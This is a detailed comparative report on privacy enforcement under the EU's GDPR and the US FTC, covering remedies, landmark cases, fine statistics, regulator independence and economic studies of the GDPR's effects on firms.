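For decades, courts also let the FTC recover money for consumers under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows the agency to seek a "permanent injunction". The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) calls this the agency's primary route to money for first-time violations. The Supreme Court unanimously ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), overturning a $1.27 billion award against Scott Tucker and his payday lending companies.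 The court reasoned that an injunction addresses future conduct, not repayment for past conduct, and that Congress had provided for repayment elsewhere in the statute, with conditions.

The conditions in Section 19 are demanding. Unless the company broke an FTC rule, the agency must first win its administrative case and any appeals. It must then prove in federal court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". Many privacy violations, such as a careless security failure or a confusing setting, would not meet that standard.

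The dating site OkCupid benefited from these limits. In 2014 its founders, who had invested in the facial recognition company Clarifai, gave Clarifai nearly three million user photos, along with location and other data, which OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow. The FTC also alleged that OkCupid and its parent company Match had tried to obstruct the investigation. In the March 2026 settlement, the two companies agreed not to misrepresent their privacy practices but paid nothing. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) points out that, unlike many earlier FTC privacy orders, this one did not require a compliance programme or a notice to users.

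Seven months earlier, Match had agreed to pay $14 million over misleading subscription offers and billing practices. The FTC also relied on a specific statute about online subscriptions in that case, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The difference in money is therefore weak evidence of which practice was worse for users.

A company may also agree to pay in a settlement even if the FTC would have struggled to win the money in court. The antivirus company Avast, for example, agreed in 2024 to pay $16.5 million after selling its users' browsing histories. Since *AMG*, the FTC has had less leverage in such negotiations.

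### Facebook's second violation

In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC consent order that prohibited it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to run a reasonable privacy programme. It paid no penalty. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order, mainly by sharing data about users' friends with outside apps even when those friends had chosen more restrictive settings. Facebook settled for $5 billion.

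The FTC's penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion. A GDPR fine based on the same revenue would have been capped at 4%, or about $2.2 billion. The consumer-harm foundation can therefore produce large penalties. But the FTC needed two cases, seven years apart, to obtain this penalty, and the money went to the US Treasury rather than to users.

The new 20-year order also regulates how Facebook makes decisions. Facebook must review every new or changed product for privacy before launch and document its decisions. An independent committee of the board oversees the programme, and Mark Zuckerberg must certify compliance every quarter and faces civil and criminal penalties if he does so falsely. Many of these duties resemble those in the GDPR, but they apply only to Facebook, and only because it had already broken the law. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement.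 One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did not change the advertising business that had given Facebook a reason to collect so much data.

### Orders to delete models

The FTC has used a remedy that takes away some of what a company gained without requiring a payment. It alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used millions of faces from users' photos to develop facial recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. It also alleged that the company had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos from the closed accounts and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

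If the order had required Everalbum to delete only the photos, the company could have kept a product built with them. A trained model retains much of the commercial value of its training data, so a company might readily give up the data once training is over. The order removed that advantage by requiring Everalbum to delete the models as well.

In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms it had built with children's data. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that it had never properly tested the system's accuracy. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for five years and to delete the photos and any data, models or algorithms derived from them, as Inside Privacy reported. The FTC also required it to tell outside companies to delete theirs. In a 2024 settlement,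 Avast agreed to delete products and algorithms derived from browsing data.

The agency has since become less enthusiastic about such deletions. According to Law360, Commissioner Mark Meador called them "the more extreme measures" on the day of the OkCupid settlement, though he said all options remained available. The settlement required no deletion. Clarifai nevertheless told the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai had made no promise to OkCupid's users, whereas under the GDPR it would have needed its own lawful basis for using their photos.

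All these companies agreed to delete their models, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could have forced them to. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board accepted that an authority may order a model erased if it was developed with unlawfully processed data and erasure is proportionate. Proportionality will matter most for large models. Everalbum's technology depended heavily on its users' faces, but a language model might be trained on trillions of words, with only a small share processed unlawfully. Deleting the whole model would also destroy much lawful work, so a regulator would probably look for a less drastic remedy first.

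### Private lawsuits in the United States

Private parties cannot sue under Section 5, so their claims depend on other laws, such as state consumer protection acts and statutes that cover one kind of data. Some of these laws set damages in advance, so claimants don't have to put a dollar value on a loss of privacy. In federal court, however, *Spokeo* still requires each claimant to show a concrete injury. This requirement can greatly shrink a class action, as it did in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021).

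In 2011, a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his TransUnion credit report listed him as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus, had compared only first and last names. It had put the same kind of alert on the files of 8,184 other people in the class action. A jury awarded each class member about $7,300, or $60 million in total, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million.

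The Supreme Court divided the class by what had happened to each report:

| Class members | What TransUnion did | Standing to claim damages for the inaccurate file |
|---|---|---|
| 1,853 | Sent the misleading report to a business | Yes, because this resembles defamation |
| 6,332 | Kept the alert in its internal files | No, because no outsider saw it |

Justice Kavanaugh, writing for a five-justice majority, compared the second group to people described in a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. A risk of future harm can justify an injunction, but it supports a claim for damages only if the harm occurs or the risk itself causes some other injury. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that breaking a duty owed to a particular person had historically been enough to let that person sue. On that view, all 8,185 class members could sue, because the statute required TransUnion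 to take reasonable care over each person's file.

The 6,332 people whose files no third party had accessed might not have done much better with a damages claim in Europe. Allnutt and Becker think a person claiming loss of control will arguably have to show such access. Some might have proved distress if they knew about the alert. The larger difference is that a data protection authority could have fined TransUnion for all 8,185 inaccurate files.

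*TransUnion* does not bind state courts, which have their own rules on standing. Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act comes closer to a rights-based foundation than most American privacy law. A company must get a person's written consent before collecting a fingerprint, face scan or similar identifier. If the company does not, the person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a theme park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without his mother's consent. The Illinois Supreme Court held that she could sue on his behalf without showing any injury beyond the violation of his rights.

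The same court ruled in 2023 that a company commits a new violation each time it scans someone. An employee who clocked in and out by fingerprint on 250 days would have been scanned 500 times and could have sought $500,000. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, estimated that it could owe its workers $17 billion. In August 2024 Illinois amended the law so that a person can recover only once from a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method. The employee's claim would fall to $1,000, or $5,000 if the company was reckless. The amendment did not require proof of harm. Federal trial judges disagreed about whether it applied to scans made before it passed.

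Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a class action under Illinois's biometric privacy law over a feature that suggested names for faces in photos. The FTC had included the same feature in its 2019 case against the company. About 22% of the class filed claims, an unusually large share, and each claimant received at least $345 without having to show that the feature had harmed them.

### One violation, several possible sums

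Suppose a firm with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion shares its 10 million users' data with another company, without a lawful basis and contrary to its own privacy policy. For simplicity, suppose also that all the users live in the EU for the European figures and in the United States for the FTC figures. For the Illinois figures, suppose that 500,000 of them live in Illinois and that the firm had scanned their faces without consent.

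| Claim or case | Legal maximum | More likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR fine | €400 million (4% of turnover) | About €20 million to €110 million |
| GDPR damages at €100 each | €1 billion | €10 million if 1% of users claim and win |
| First FTC case under Section 5 | No civil penalty; refunds only under Section 19 | A consent order, possibly with a negotiated payment |
| FTC case for breaking an earlier order | $53,088 per violation, with no overall cap | Uncertain; €900 million at Facebook's 9% of revenue |
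| Illinois biometric claims | $500 million if negligent, $2.5 billion if reckless | About $50 million |

The likely GDPR fine for this firm is 0.2% or 1.1% of its turnover, the same percentages as Meta's two fines. Two fines against one very large company are a small sample. The higher figure, which works out at €11 per user, is probably the better guide because this firm had no lawful basis at all.

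Damages would exceed the maximum fine only if more than 40% of users claimed and won. That is unlikely when each person stands to gain €100 and must show that the disclosure affected them, although associations can combine claims in some countries. If people claimed at the same rate as in the Illinois case against Facebook, the total would be €220 million. The €100 benchmark comes from data that strangers had made public. A court might award less for a transfer to one company, or more if the data were sensitive.

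Illuminate Education is a good comparison for the first FTC case. The school software company suffered a breach affecting more than 10.1 million students, and the FTC gave final approval to its consent order with the company on 5 June 2026 (Alston & Bird, 2026). The company had to delete unnecessary data, limit how long it keeps the rest and improve its security (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*, 2026). California, Connecticut and New York, which have their own penalty powers, had already obtained $5.1 million from the company.

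If the firm broke its consent order and a court counted each of the 10 million users as a separate violation, the penalty could in theory exceed $530 billion, but no court would impose that on a firm of this size. The Facebook settlement is a more realistic guide. It is the largest the FTC has reached over privacy, though, so most firms that break an order could expect to pay a much smaller share of their revenue. The Illinois estimate is also based on Facebook, which paid less than a tenth of what its class could have claimed at $1,000 each.

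## How intensively has each been enforced?

European authorities have taken far more enforcement actions over personal data than American authorities have, but American authorities have obtained more money. Fines under the GDPR have totaled about €7.1 billion since 2018, and six American settlements from the same period total more. American companies have paid most of what they agreed to pay, while much of the European total is still under appeal.

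### Europe's fines

DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), which covers the EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, puts fines at about €1.2 billion in the latest year, much the same as the year before. The regulators' own figures are close. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) lists 2,161 fines in 30 countries for 2025, worth €1.161 billion, although the text of the same annual report gives €1.146 billion.

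Totals since 2018 are less certain. The *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026 Executive Summary* (2026), by another law firm, CMS, counts €6.11 billion in fines, averaging €2.28 million each. That average implies about 2,700 fines in eight years, not many more than the official count for 2025 alone. CMS says the real number of cases is probably much higher because many authorities do not publish every fine.

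Four fines made up 87% of the total amount fined in 2025. According to apd.cat's *Europe imposed more than 330 sanctions for data protection in 2025*, TikTok was fined €530 million, Google €200 million and €125 million, and the clothing retailer SHEIN €150 million. The other 2,157 fines averaged about €72,000. Slovakia issued the most fines, 542, but they averaged €865. Germany issued 499 fines worth €48 million, of which €45 million came from two fines on one telecommunications company.

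France issued the Google and SHEIN fines over cookies and advertising in Gmail, which fall largely under separate "e-privacy" rules. DLA Piper warns that the French figures mix the two kinds of fine. Without the three Google and SHEIN fines, the 2025 total drops to about €686 million, of which TikTok's fine makes up 77%.

### Why so much depends on Ireland

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads any cross-border case against it. Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland. The Irish authority has therefore imposed €4.04 billion in fines, 57% of DLA Piper's total, including eight of the ten largest. Five of those ten were against Meta or its subsidiaries and came to €2.35 billion, a third of all GDPR fines. Luxembourg has the third-highest total, almost entirely because of one €746 million fine on Amazon.

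Ireland imposed some of these fines only after the EDPB had ruled on the cases. Authorities in other countries can object to the lead authority's draft decision, and if they cannot agree, the EDPB decides. The privacy group noyb, which Max Schrems founded after winning the case named after him, represents individuals in complaints to data protection authorities and in lawsuits against companies. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) points out that its two largest cases against Meta, worth almost €1.6 billion, went to the EDPB before Ireland imposed the fines. In one of them, the EDPB also found that the Irish authority should have investigated Meta's use of sensitive data. The Irish authority sued the EDPB over this finding and lost in January 2025.

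McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* notes that the EDPB made no such binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, which the EDPB takes as a sign of growing agreement. That may be right, since cross-border cases rose from 350 to 414 over the same two years. The lack of decisions could also mean that other authorities have become less willing to challenge Ireland.

### Fines imposed and fines paid

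Ireland can collect a fine only after a court confirms it, and an appeal delays confirmation for years. It has collected around €20 million, about 0.5% of the fines it has imposed, according to Irish press reports. noyb's cases have led to €2 billion in fines across Europe, many of them uncollected for the same reason, according to noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

Meta and TikTok are also challenging several of the EDPB's binding decisions in the EU courts. The resulting fines come to about €2.3 billion, a third of the GDPR total, and could still be reduced or cancelled.

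Some fines have changed on appeal. A German court cut a €9.55 million fine on the telecommunications company 1&1 to €900,000 in 2020, and an Austrian court annulled an €18 million fine on the postal company the same year. In Denmark, where courts set fines, a higher court raised a furniture company's fine from €13,300 to about €200,700. Amazon lost its first appeal in March 2025 but could take the case further. CMS's total later grew by only €488 million in a year that included TikTok's €530 million fine, so at least one large older fine must have dropped out of its count.

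A company with no office or assets in Europe might not pay European fines. Clearview AI built a facial recognition database from billions of photos it found online. Authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it about €100 million in total, and the privacy group noyb reports that it ignored the fines. noyb has since filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. An American class action, based largely on Illinois's biometric privacy law, obtained a 23% stake in Clearview, worth an estimated $52 million, for the people in its database.

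### What happens to a complaint

Between 2018 and 2023, 1.3% of cases before European data protection authorities ended in a fine, according to noyb's analysis of EDPB statistics. The share was 0.26% in Ireland, 0.10% in France and 0.03% in the Netherlands. Slovakia had the highest, at 6.84%. noyb concludes that the authorities lack the will to enforce the law, and it contrasts Spain's 378 data protection fines in 2022 with the country's 3.7 million speeding tickets.

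The comparison with speeding is weak, because a speed camera has already measured the offence, while a complaint is an untested allegation. Many complaints are unfounded, and an authority can resolve a valid one with an order or a settlement. The share of complaints that lead to a fine also doesn't measure how large the fines are. France and Ireland are near the bottom of noyb's ranking but impose the highest total fines, while Slovakia's many fines are tiny. The low percentage does show that someone who complains should not expect the company to be fined.

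The delays are harder to defend:

- noyb complained in December 2019 about cookies on *Vanity Fair*'s French website. The French authority fined the publisher €750,000 in November 2025.
- In January 2019 it complained that YouTube had not given a user full access to their data. The Austrian authority ordered YouTube to comply in August 2025.
- In August 2020 it filed 101 complaints about websites that sent data to Google or Facebook in the United States. noyb's *101 complaints overview* (2023) shows 73 still pending three years later and nine won. Authorities had closed another ten without a ruling, mostly because the website had stopped using the tool.

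noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023) reports that authorities had yet to decide more than 85% of the organization's roughly 800 cases, and that 470 had been waiting for over 18 months. At the end of 2025, noyb had 460 cases pending. The backlog has probably shrunk, though noyb may not have counted it the same way both times. noyb chooses difficult cases against large companies, so its experience is not typical. Simpler national cases can be much faster. Estonia took 19 months to fine a pharmaceutical wholesaler €3 million over a data leak.

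The EU has responded with a regulation on cross-border procedure, which will apply from April 2027. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to investigate, with up to 12 more for complex cases. Ireland's TikTok case took 43 months, 16 months longer than the new rules would allow even for a complex case. Authorities' ability to meet the deadlines will depend partly on their resources.

### Staff and budgets

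European authorities had a combined budget of more than €330 million in 2022, by noyb's count. The FTC's entire budget was about $426 million in 2024, which also had to cover merger reviews, fraud cases and the rest of its work. In 2019 its chairman told Congress that about 40 employees worked full time on privacy and data security, compared with about 500 at the British authority and 110 at the Irish one. In 2025 a later chairman planned to cut the agency's total staff from about 1,300 to 1,100.

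Larger budgets have not reliably led to more fines. The Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years, but in 2023 it spent almost €37 million and imposed only €2 million in fines. A single year's ratio of fines to spending is a poor measure of an authority's work, though noyb presents the 2023 figures as a failure. A year later, the authority fined Uber €290 million, nearly eight times what it had spent in 2023.

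MLex's *EU privacy watchdogs tackle surge in AI-driven GDPR complaints* reports that European privacy authorities received many more complaints in 2025, a record for many of them. Companies also notified them of an average of 443 data breaches a day, up 22% in a year. Yet Austria's authority announced in September 2025 that budget cuts were forcing it to restrict its work. noyb has complained to the European Commission that Austria is breaking its duty under the GDPR to fund the authority properly.

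### The FTC's cases

The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), delivered to a Senate committee in April, counts more than 100 privacy cases and about 90 data security cases in over three decades. At the end of 2017, the FTC had counted more than 50 privacy cases and more than 60 data security cases. It has therefore brought about ten cases a year since then, about six on privacy and four on data security. The FTC separately counts more than 170 spam and telemarketing cases.

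The testimony describes ten privacy and data security cases from the preceding 15 months, at least three of which had begun earlier. Only Disney paid a penalty to the federal government, $10 million for letting YouTube collect children's data. A toy maker's $500,000 penalty was suspended because the company could not pay, and the operator of Pornhub paid $5 million to the state of Utah. General Motors, which had allegedly sold millions of drivers' location and driving data without proper consent, accepted restrictions but paid nothing.

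In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over FTC claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The FTC used the same online subscriptions statute it had used against Match. The payment was half of Facebook's 2019 privacy penalty and 250 times what Disney paid. Consumer-harm enforcement therefore produced large payments in 2025, but mostly for unwanted charges, which are easier to measure than a loss of privacy.

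Noyb's 1.3% has no American equivalent, because the FTC uses complaints to choose its cases and does not decide them individually. In the 2025 fiscal year it received more than 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls, but it has brought only 175 cases against unwanted telemarketing in its history. If it had to handle each complaint, as a European authority must, its rate would look far worse.

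The FTC's speed varies as much as Europe's. It announced its investigation of Facebook in March 2018 and settled 16 months later. It sued the location data broker Kochava in August 2022 and did not reach a proposed settlement until February 2026.

### The states and the largest settlements

Since the Facebook case, state attorneys general have reached most of the largest privacy settlements between companies and American regulators. Texas alone has obtained $2.8 billion from two companies.

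| Settlement | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| FTC and Facebook, for breaking its 2012 order | 2019 | $5 billion |
| Texas and Meta, over facial recognition | 2024 | $1.4 billion |
| Texas and Google, over location, private browsing and biometric data | 2025 | $1.375 billion |
| FTC, other federal regulators and states, and Equifax, over its data breach | 2019 | At least $575 million |
| 40 states and Google, over location tracking | 2022 | $391.5 million |
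| FTC and Epic Games, over children's data | 2022 | $275 million |

These six settlements total about $9 billion, or €7.6 billion at DLA Piper's exchange rate. The Facebook penalty alone exceeds all of Ireland's GDPR fines combined. Google's 2025 settlement with a single state is worth about €1.17 billion, roughly the total of the 2,161 fines that 30 European countries imposed that year.

Only part of this money belongs to the consumer-harm foundation. Texas sued Meta mainly under a state law that requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing their biometric data. Epic's penalty came under the federal children's data law, which requires parental consent. Neither law requires proof of harm to establish a violation, so in this respect both are closer to the rights-based foundation. About two thirds of the $9 billion came from Facebook, Equifax and the 40-state settlement,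 in cases based mainly on deception, unfairness or the breach of an order based on them.

Other states have recovered far less. California has the country's only regulator devoted to privacy, and the agency's largest fine in 2025 was $1.35 million, against the farm supplies chain Tractor Supply. The protection Americans get from their state therefore depends heavily on its laws and on how ambitious its attorney general is.

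### Which enforced more?

| Measure | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 2,161 fines in 2025 | About ten FTC cases a year, plus state cases |
| Money since 2018 | About €7.1 billion imposed | About €7.6 billion in six settlements |
| Money collected | Much of it delayed by appeals | Mostly paid |
| Specialist staff | About 110 in Ireland alone in 2019 | About 40 at the FTC in 2019 |
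| Time to resolve large cases | Often three to six years | From 16 months to more than three years |

Europe took more enforcement actions, against a wider range of companies and public bodies. In 2025 its authorities fined banks, pharmacies, municipalities and a political party's local branch, many of which would never have attracted the FTC's attention. The United States obtained more money and collected it sooner, but its lead in total money depends on the Facebook penalty. The other five settlements are together worth €3.4 billion, less than half the European total.

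These figures don't measure deterrence, because a small number of fines could mean either that companies obey the law or that nobody enforces it. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67% said a fine on their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and 62% said the same of fines on other organisations. The respondents' advice carries more weight when fines are likely, so their opinions are only modest evidence of what companies do.

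### Who controls the regulator?

How intensively a regulator enforces the law depends partly on who can dismiss its leaders. Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to oversee data protection. In 2014, the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection supervisor's term early when it reorganised the office. In the US, by contrast, the president can now dismiss FTC commissioners before their terms end.

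Congress gave FTC commissioners seven-year terms and allowed a president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this limit on removal in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), after President Roosevelt dismissed a commissioner over policy differences. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of those grounds. Slaughter sued, and the Supreme Court sided with the President in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

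Defenders of the ruling argue that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, and that the FTC uses this power when it investigates companies, sues them and seeks penalties. Voters cannot remove commissioners who use it badly, but they can remove a president who is responsible for those commissioners. Defenders also think the 1935 decision rested on an outdated picture of the FTC as a body that mainly advised Congress and decided cases.

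Critics reply that Congress deliberately protected the FTC from political pressure and that this worked for 90 years. A president who can dismiss commissioners at will can also pressure them to spare an ally or pursue an opponent. Commissioners from the other party had been a check on such pressure, because they saw the evidence and could object publicly. Slaughter was one of the two who voted against the 2019 Facebook settlement because they thought it was too weak. In early 2026 only two commissioners remained, both Republicans.

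Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, points to the policy statement on AI that the FTC released within days of the ruling. The statement closely follows the administration's AI agenda and asserts that Section 5 could override some state AI laws, although the FTC Act does not expressly provide for this. The timing is weak evidence that the ruling caused this alignment, because the FTC was already following the President's priorities. In April testimony, before the ruling, it described itself as often the "tip of the spear" for them. The dismissals of FTC commissioners probably mattered more than the ruling that later approved them.

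The FTC responds that it enforces the laws Congress passed and does not "pick and choose" among them. It still acts against large companies, as in its cases against Amazon, Disney and General Motors. But the number of cases does not show which investigations it dropped or never opened.

Legal independence has not protected European authorities from every kind of influence. A government can cut an authority's budget, as Austria did, and usually helps choose its leaders. In 2025 Ireland appointed a former Facebook lobbyist as one of its three data protection commissioners. noyb sees growing political pressure on authorities to interpret the GDPR in favour of business. But a European government that dismissed a commissioner over policy would be breaking EU law, and the Commission could take it to court.

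*Slaughter* could also affect data transfers from Europe. The EU lets companies send personal data to American firms that join the Data Privacy Framework, the successor to Privacy Shield, and relies partly on the FTC to enforce the framework's rules. Under the GDPR, the European Commission must consider whether the receiving country has an independent regulator. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, but DLA Piper notes that the court judged the facts as they stood in July 2023, before the dismissals. The French politician who brought that case has appealed, and a new challenge could rely on what has happened since.

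## How has each changed what firms do with data?

European firms stored less data after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and for a few months websites shared their European visitors' data with fewer outside companies. Developers also launched fewer apps, and investors backed fewer young technology companies. Researchers know much less about the effects of Section 5. They have studied the GDPR using records from thousands of firms and millions of apps, but the evidence on American consumer-harm law consists mostly of interviews.

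Economists usually study the GDPR by comparing firms it covers with similar firms it does not, before and after May 2018. Suppose European firms' data storage grew by 10% over two years while American firms' grew by 30%. Economists using this method would attribute the 20-percentage-point difference to the GDPR. That is reasonable only if storage would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups, and if the GDPR did not change the American firms' behavior.

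### Less data

The broadest evidence comes from cloud computing, in which firms rent storage and computing power over the internet. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from one large provider. It compares about 16,300 firms that used data centres only in Europe with about 16,400 that used them only in the United States, allowing for differences in industry and earlier cloud use. Johnson's (2022) review of the field, *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, identifies the provider as Microsoft, which also employs one of the 2024 paper's authors.

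In the first year of the GDPR, the European firms' storage fell by 13% relative to the American firms', and by 26% in the second year. Their use of computing power fell by 8% and then 15%. Because the fall in storage is relative, the European firms may have added data more slowly rather than deleted any. The fall in computing suggests that they did more than clear out unused files, which need no computing.

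The effect on storage was largest in manufacturing, at 40%, compared with 25% in software and 18% in services. Manufacturers may find data easier to give up because their products depend on it less. The records show how many gigabytes a firm stored but not what the data contained, so a factory that stopped keeping machine readings would count the same as one that stopped keeping customer histories.

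Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of using data by 22% on average, and by less for larger firms. Data are a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by 0.1% to 0.6%, depending on the industry. Across all EU firms in the industries they studied, that comes to €18.1 billion a year, about two and a half times all GDPR fines since 2018. The estimate leaves out multinationals, lost innovation and any benefit from better privacy.

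When a company collects data on fewer people, those who remain can be easier to track. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, studied a company that places advertisements on travel booking sites and follows visitors with cookies, small files that identify a browser. They compared major European countries with countries outside the GDPR from April to July 2018. The number of visitors the company could see in Europe fell by 12.5%, because people who refused its cookies disappeared from its records. However, the share of the remaining visitors whom it could recognise again rose by 8%.

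The likely explanation is that some people had previously protected their privacy by deleting cookies, which made the company mistake them for someone new each time. Once these people could refuse tracking altogether, the false newcomers disappeared and the data on everyone else became cleaner. Advertisers then paid more for each remaining visitor, and the company's overall loss of revenue was not statistically significant. Pałka worried that one person's disclosure can expose others, but in this case refusing to be tracked also made other people easier to track.

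A fall in recorded data can also hide a loss of business. In *Regulating Privacy Online*, Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024) studied 1,084 online firms using Adobe's website analytics. Recorded page views and revenue from EU users both fell by 12% after the GDPR. Some visitors may still have come but refused to be recorded, which would be a gain in privacy. Others may not have come because the firms' emails and advertisements no longer reached them.

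SIEPR's *Balancing act* (2023), a summary that Goldberg wrote for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, tries to separate the effect of users' refusals from lost business. It estimates that between 0.6% and 11.7% of users refused, and that the real loss of revenue was at least 0.4%. That minimum loss is about $360 of a $9,000 weekly drop. The range is so wide that the 12% drop could be almost entirely due to refusals or mostly due to lost business. Traffic from emails and display advertisements fell the most, so at least some of the loss was probably real.

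### Fewer apps and fewer investments

The largest estimated loss is in mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47%. Many of the missing apps would have found users, since NBER's digest of the paper, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, puts the fall in successful new apps at more than 40%. The remaining apps became less intrusive, though that trend had begun before the GDPR.

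Janßen and colleagues expect consumers to lose, in the long run, about a third of the value they get from apps. That figure comes from a model of app demand and excludes the value of better privacy.

The study has no proper comparison group, because the GDPR covers any app that processes EU residents' data, wherever its developer is based. Anything else that changed in the Play Store in mid-2018 could therefore look like an effect of the GDPR. A survey of 650 German developers gives the result some support. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it probably understates the losses. Even with the survey, the evidence that the GDPR affected apps is stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of a third.

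Venture capital investment also declined. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared technology investment in the EU and the United States, and Johnson reports their main result as a 26% fall in the number of EU deals. Companies that were early-stage, depended on data or sold to consumers lost the most, as one would expect if the GDPR was the cause. But investors can move their money between the two markets. A deal that moved from Berlin to Boston would lower the EU count and raise the US count, so the comparison would overstate the GDPR's effect on Europe.

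Other measures changed little. According to Johnson, one study found that news websites produced as much new content as before, and another found no effect on the physical connections between internet networks. A study of nearly 267,000 firms found no significant change in profit margins overall, but a 1.9% reduction in data-intensive industries such as banking.

Hardly anyone has estimated the GDPR's benefits in money. Before it took effect, Sobolewski and Paliński asked Polish university students what they would pay for four of its rights, and arrived at €6.50 per person per month. If each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents would pay that much, the rights would be worth about €35 billion a year, nearly twice the production cost that Demirer and colleagues estimate. Students' answers to a hypothetical question are a poor guide to what all EU residents would pay, but the calculation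 shows that an estimate of costs alone cannot establish that the GDPR's costs exceed its benefits.

### More concentration, for a while

Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and load videos, and these vendors often receive data about visitors. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites during 2018 while appearing to be a user in France, and recorded every outside vendor that each site contacted.

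One week after the GDPR's deadline, websites were sharing visitors' data with 15% fewer vendors. Three quarters of that drop happened within a two-day window around the deadline, so a coincidence is unlikely. Websites tended to keep the largest vendors and drop smaller ones, and a standard index of market concentration rose by 17%. Google, which already had a great deal of data, increased its share of the market from 28.8% to 31.9%, according to SIEPR.

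Concentration rose whether or not a site asked for consent. Website operators chose the larger vendors, perhaps because these offered a better service or seemed legally safer. Economists had expected consent rules to favour large firms because people would more readily say yes to a familiar name, but that does not seem to explain the rise.

By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels overall. In advertising, the category that regulators criticised most, websites still used 6% fewer vendors and concentration was still 6% higher. Regulators did not fine this industry over its cookie practices until December 2020, so websites had two and a half years to learn that they risked little. But vendor use had been growing for more than a decade, and some of the rebound may just be that growth resuming.

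Most of the main studies end within two years of the deadline, which leaves the long-term effects uncertain:

| Study | Period covered after the deadline | Did the effect last? |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | To March 2020, with a further check to early 2021 | It doubled in the second year, then began to level off |
| Aridor and colleagues | About two months | Unknown |
| Goldberg and colleagues | 2018 | Unknown |
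| Janßen and colleagues | To October 2019 | New apps stayed scarce in the following quarters |
| Jia, Jin and Wagman | Short run only | Unknown |
| Johnson and colleagues | To the end of 2018 | Only in advertising |

### What Section 5 changed

The best-known research on American firms is by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who interviewed chief privacy officers at large companies. *How Privacy Policies Shape the Future of the Online Economy* (Miller, 2025), a comparison for the Mercatus Center, summarises their findings. The officers understood privacy as managing risk and meeting customers' expectations, and one described the aim as doing the right thing to keep people's trust. Bamberger and Mulligan partly credited the FTC for this view, because its creative use of broad powers meant that a company could not rely on completing a fixed set of procedures and had to consider how customers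 would react to a new use of their data.

*Privacy on the Ground* (2015) later extended the interviews to Germany, France, Spain and Britain. The American and German privacy officers were the most alike. Both tended to be senior, take part in business decisions and work through staff across the company. In France and Spain, privacy work focused more on meeting formal legal requirements. All four European countries were under the same EU directive at the time, so the rights-based foundation cannot explain why German firms resembled American ones more than French ones.

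These interviews are better evidence of how privacy officers think than of what companies did with data. For the American interviews, Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers whom their peers regarded as leaders, and leaders are likely to describe their own work favourably.

*COPPAcalypse?* is one of very few studies that measure what an FTC settlement changes. It examines YouTube's 2019 settlement over children's data. From January 2020, YouTube stopped showing personalised advertisements on videos made for children and switched off features such as notifications to subscribers. The study compares channels that made children's videos with those that did not, among 5,066 leading American channels. The children's channels produced 18% less content, and their views fell by 20%. A smaller share of what they published was original, and the largest channels gained a bigger share of the audience.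 As with the GDPR, less use of personal data came with fewer products and more concentration.

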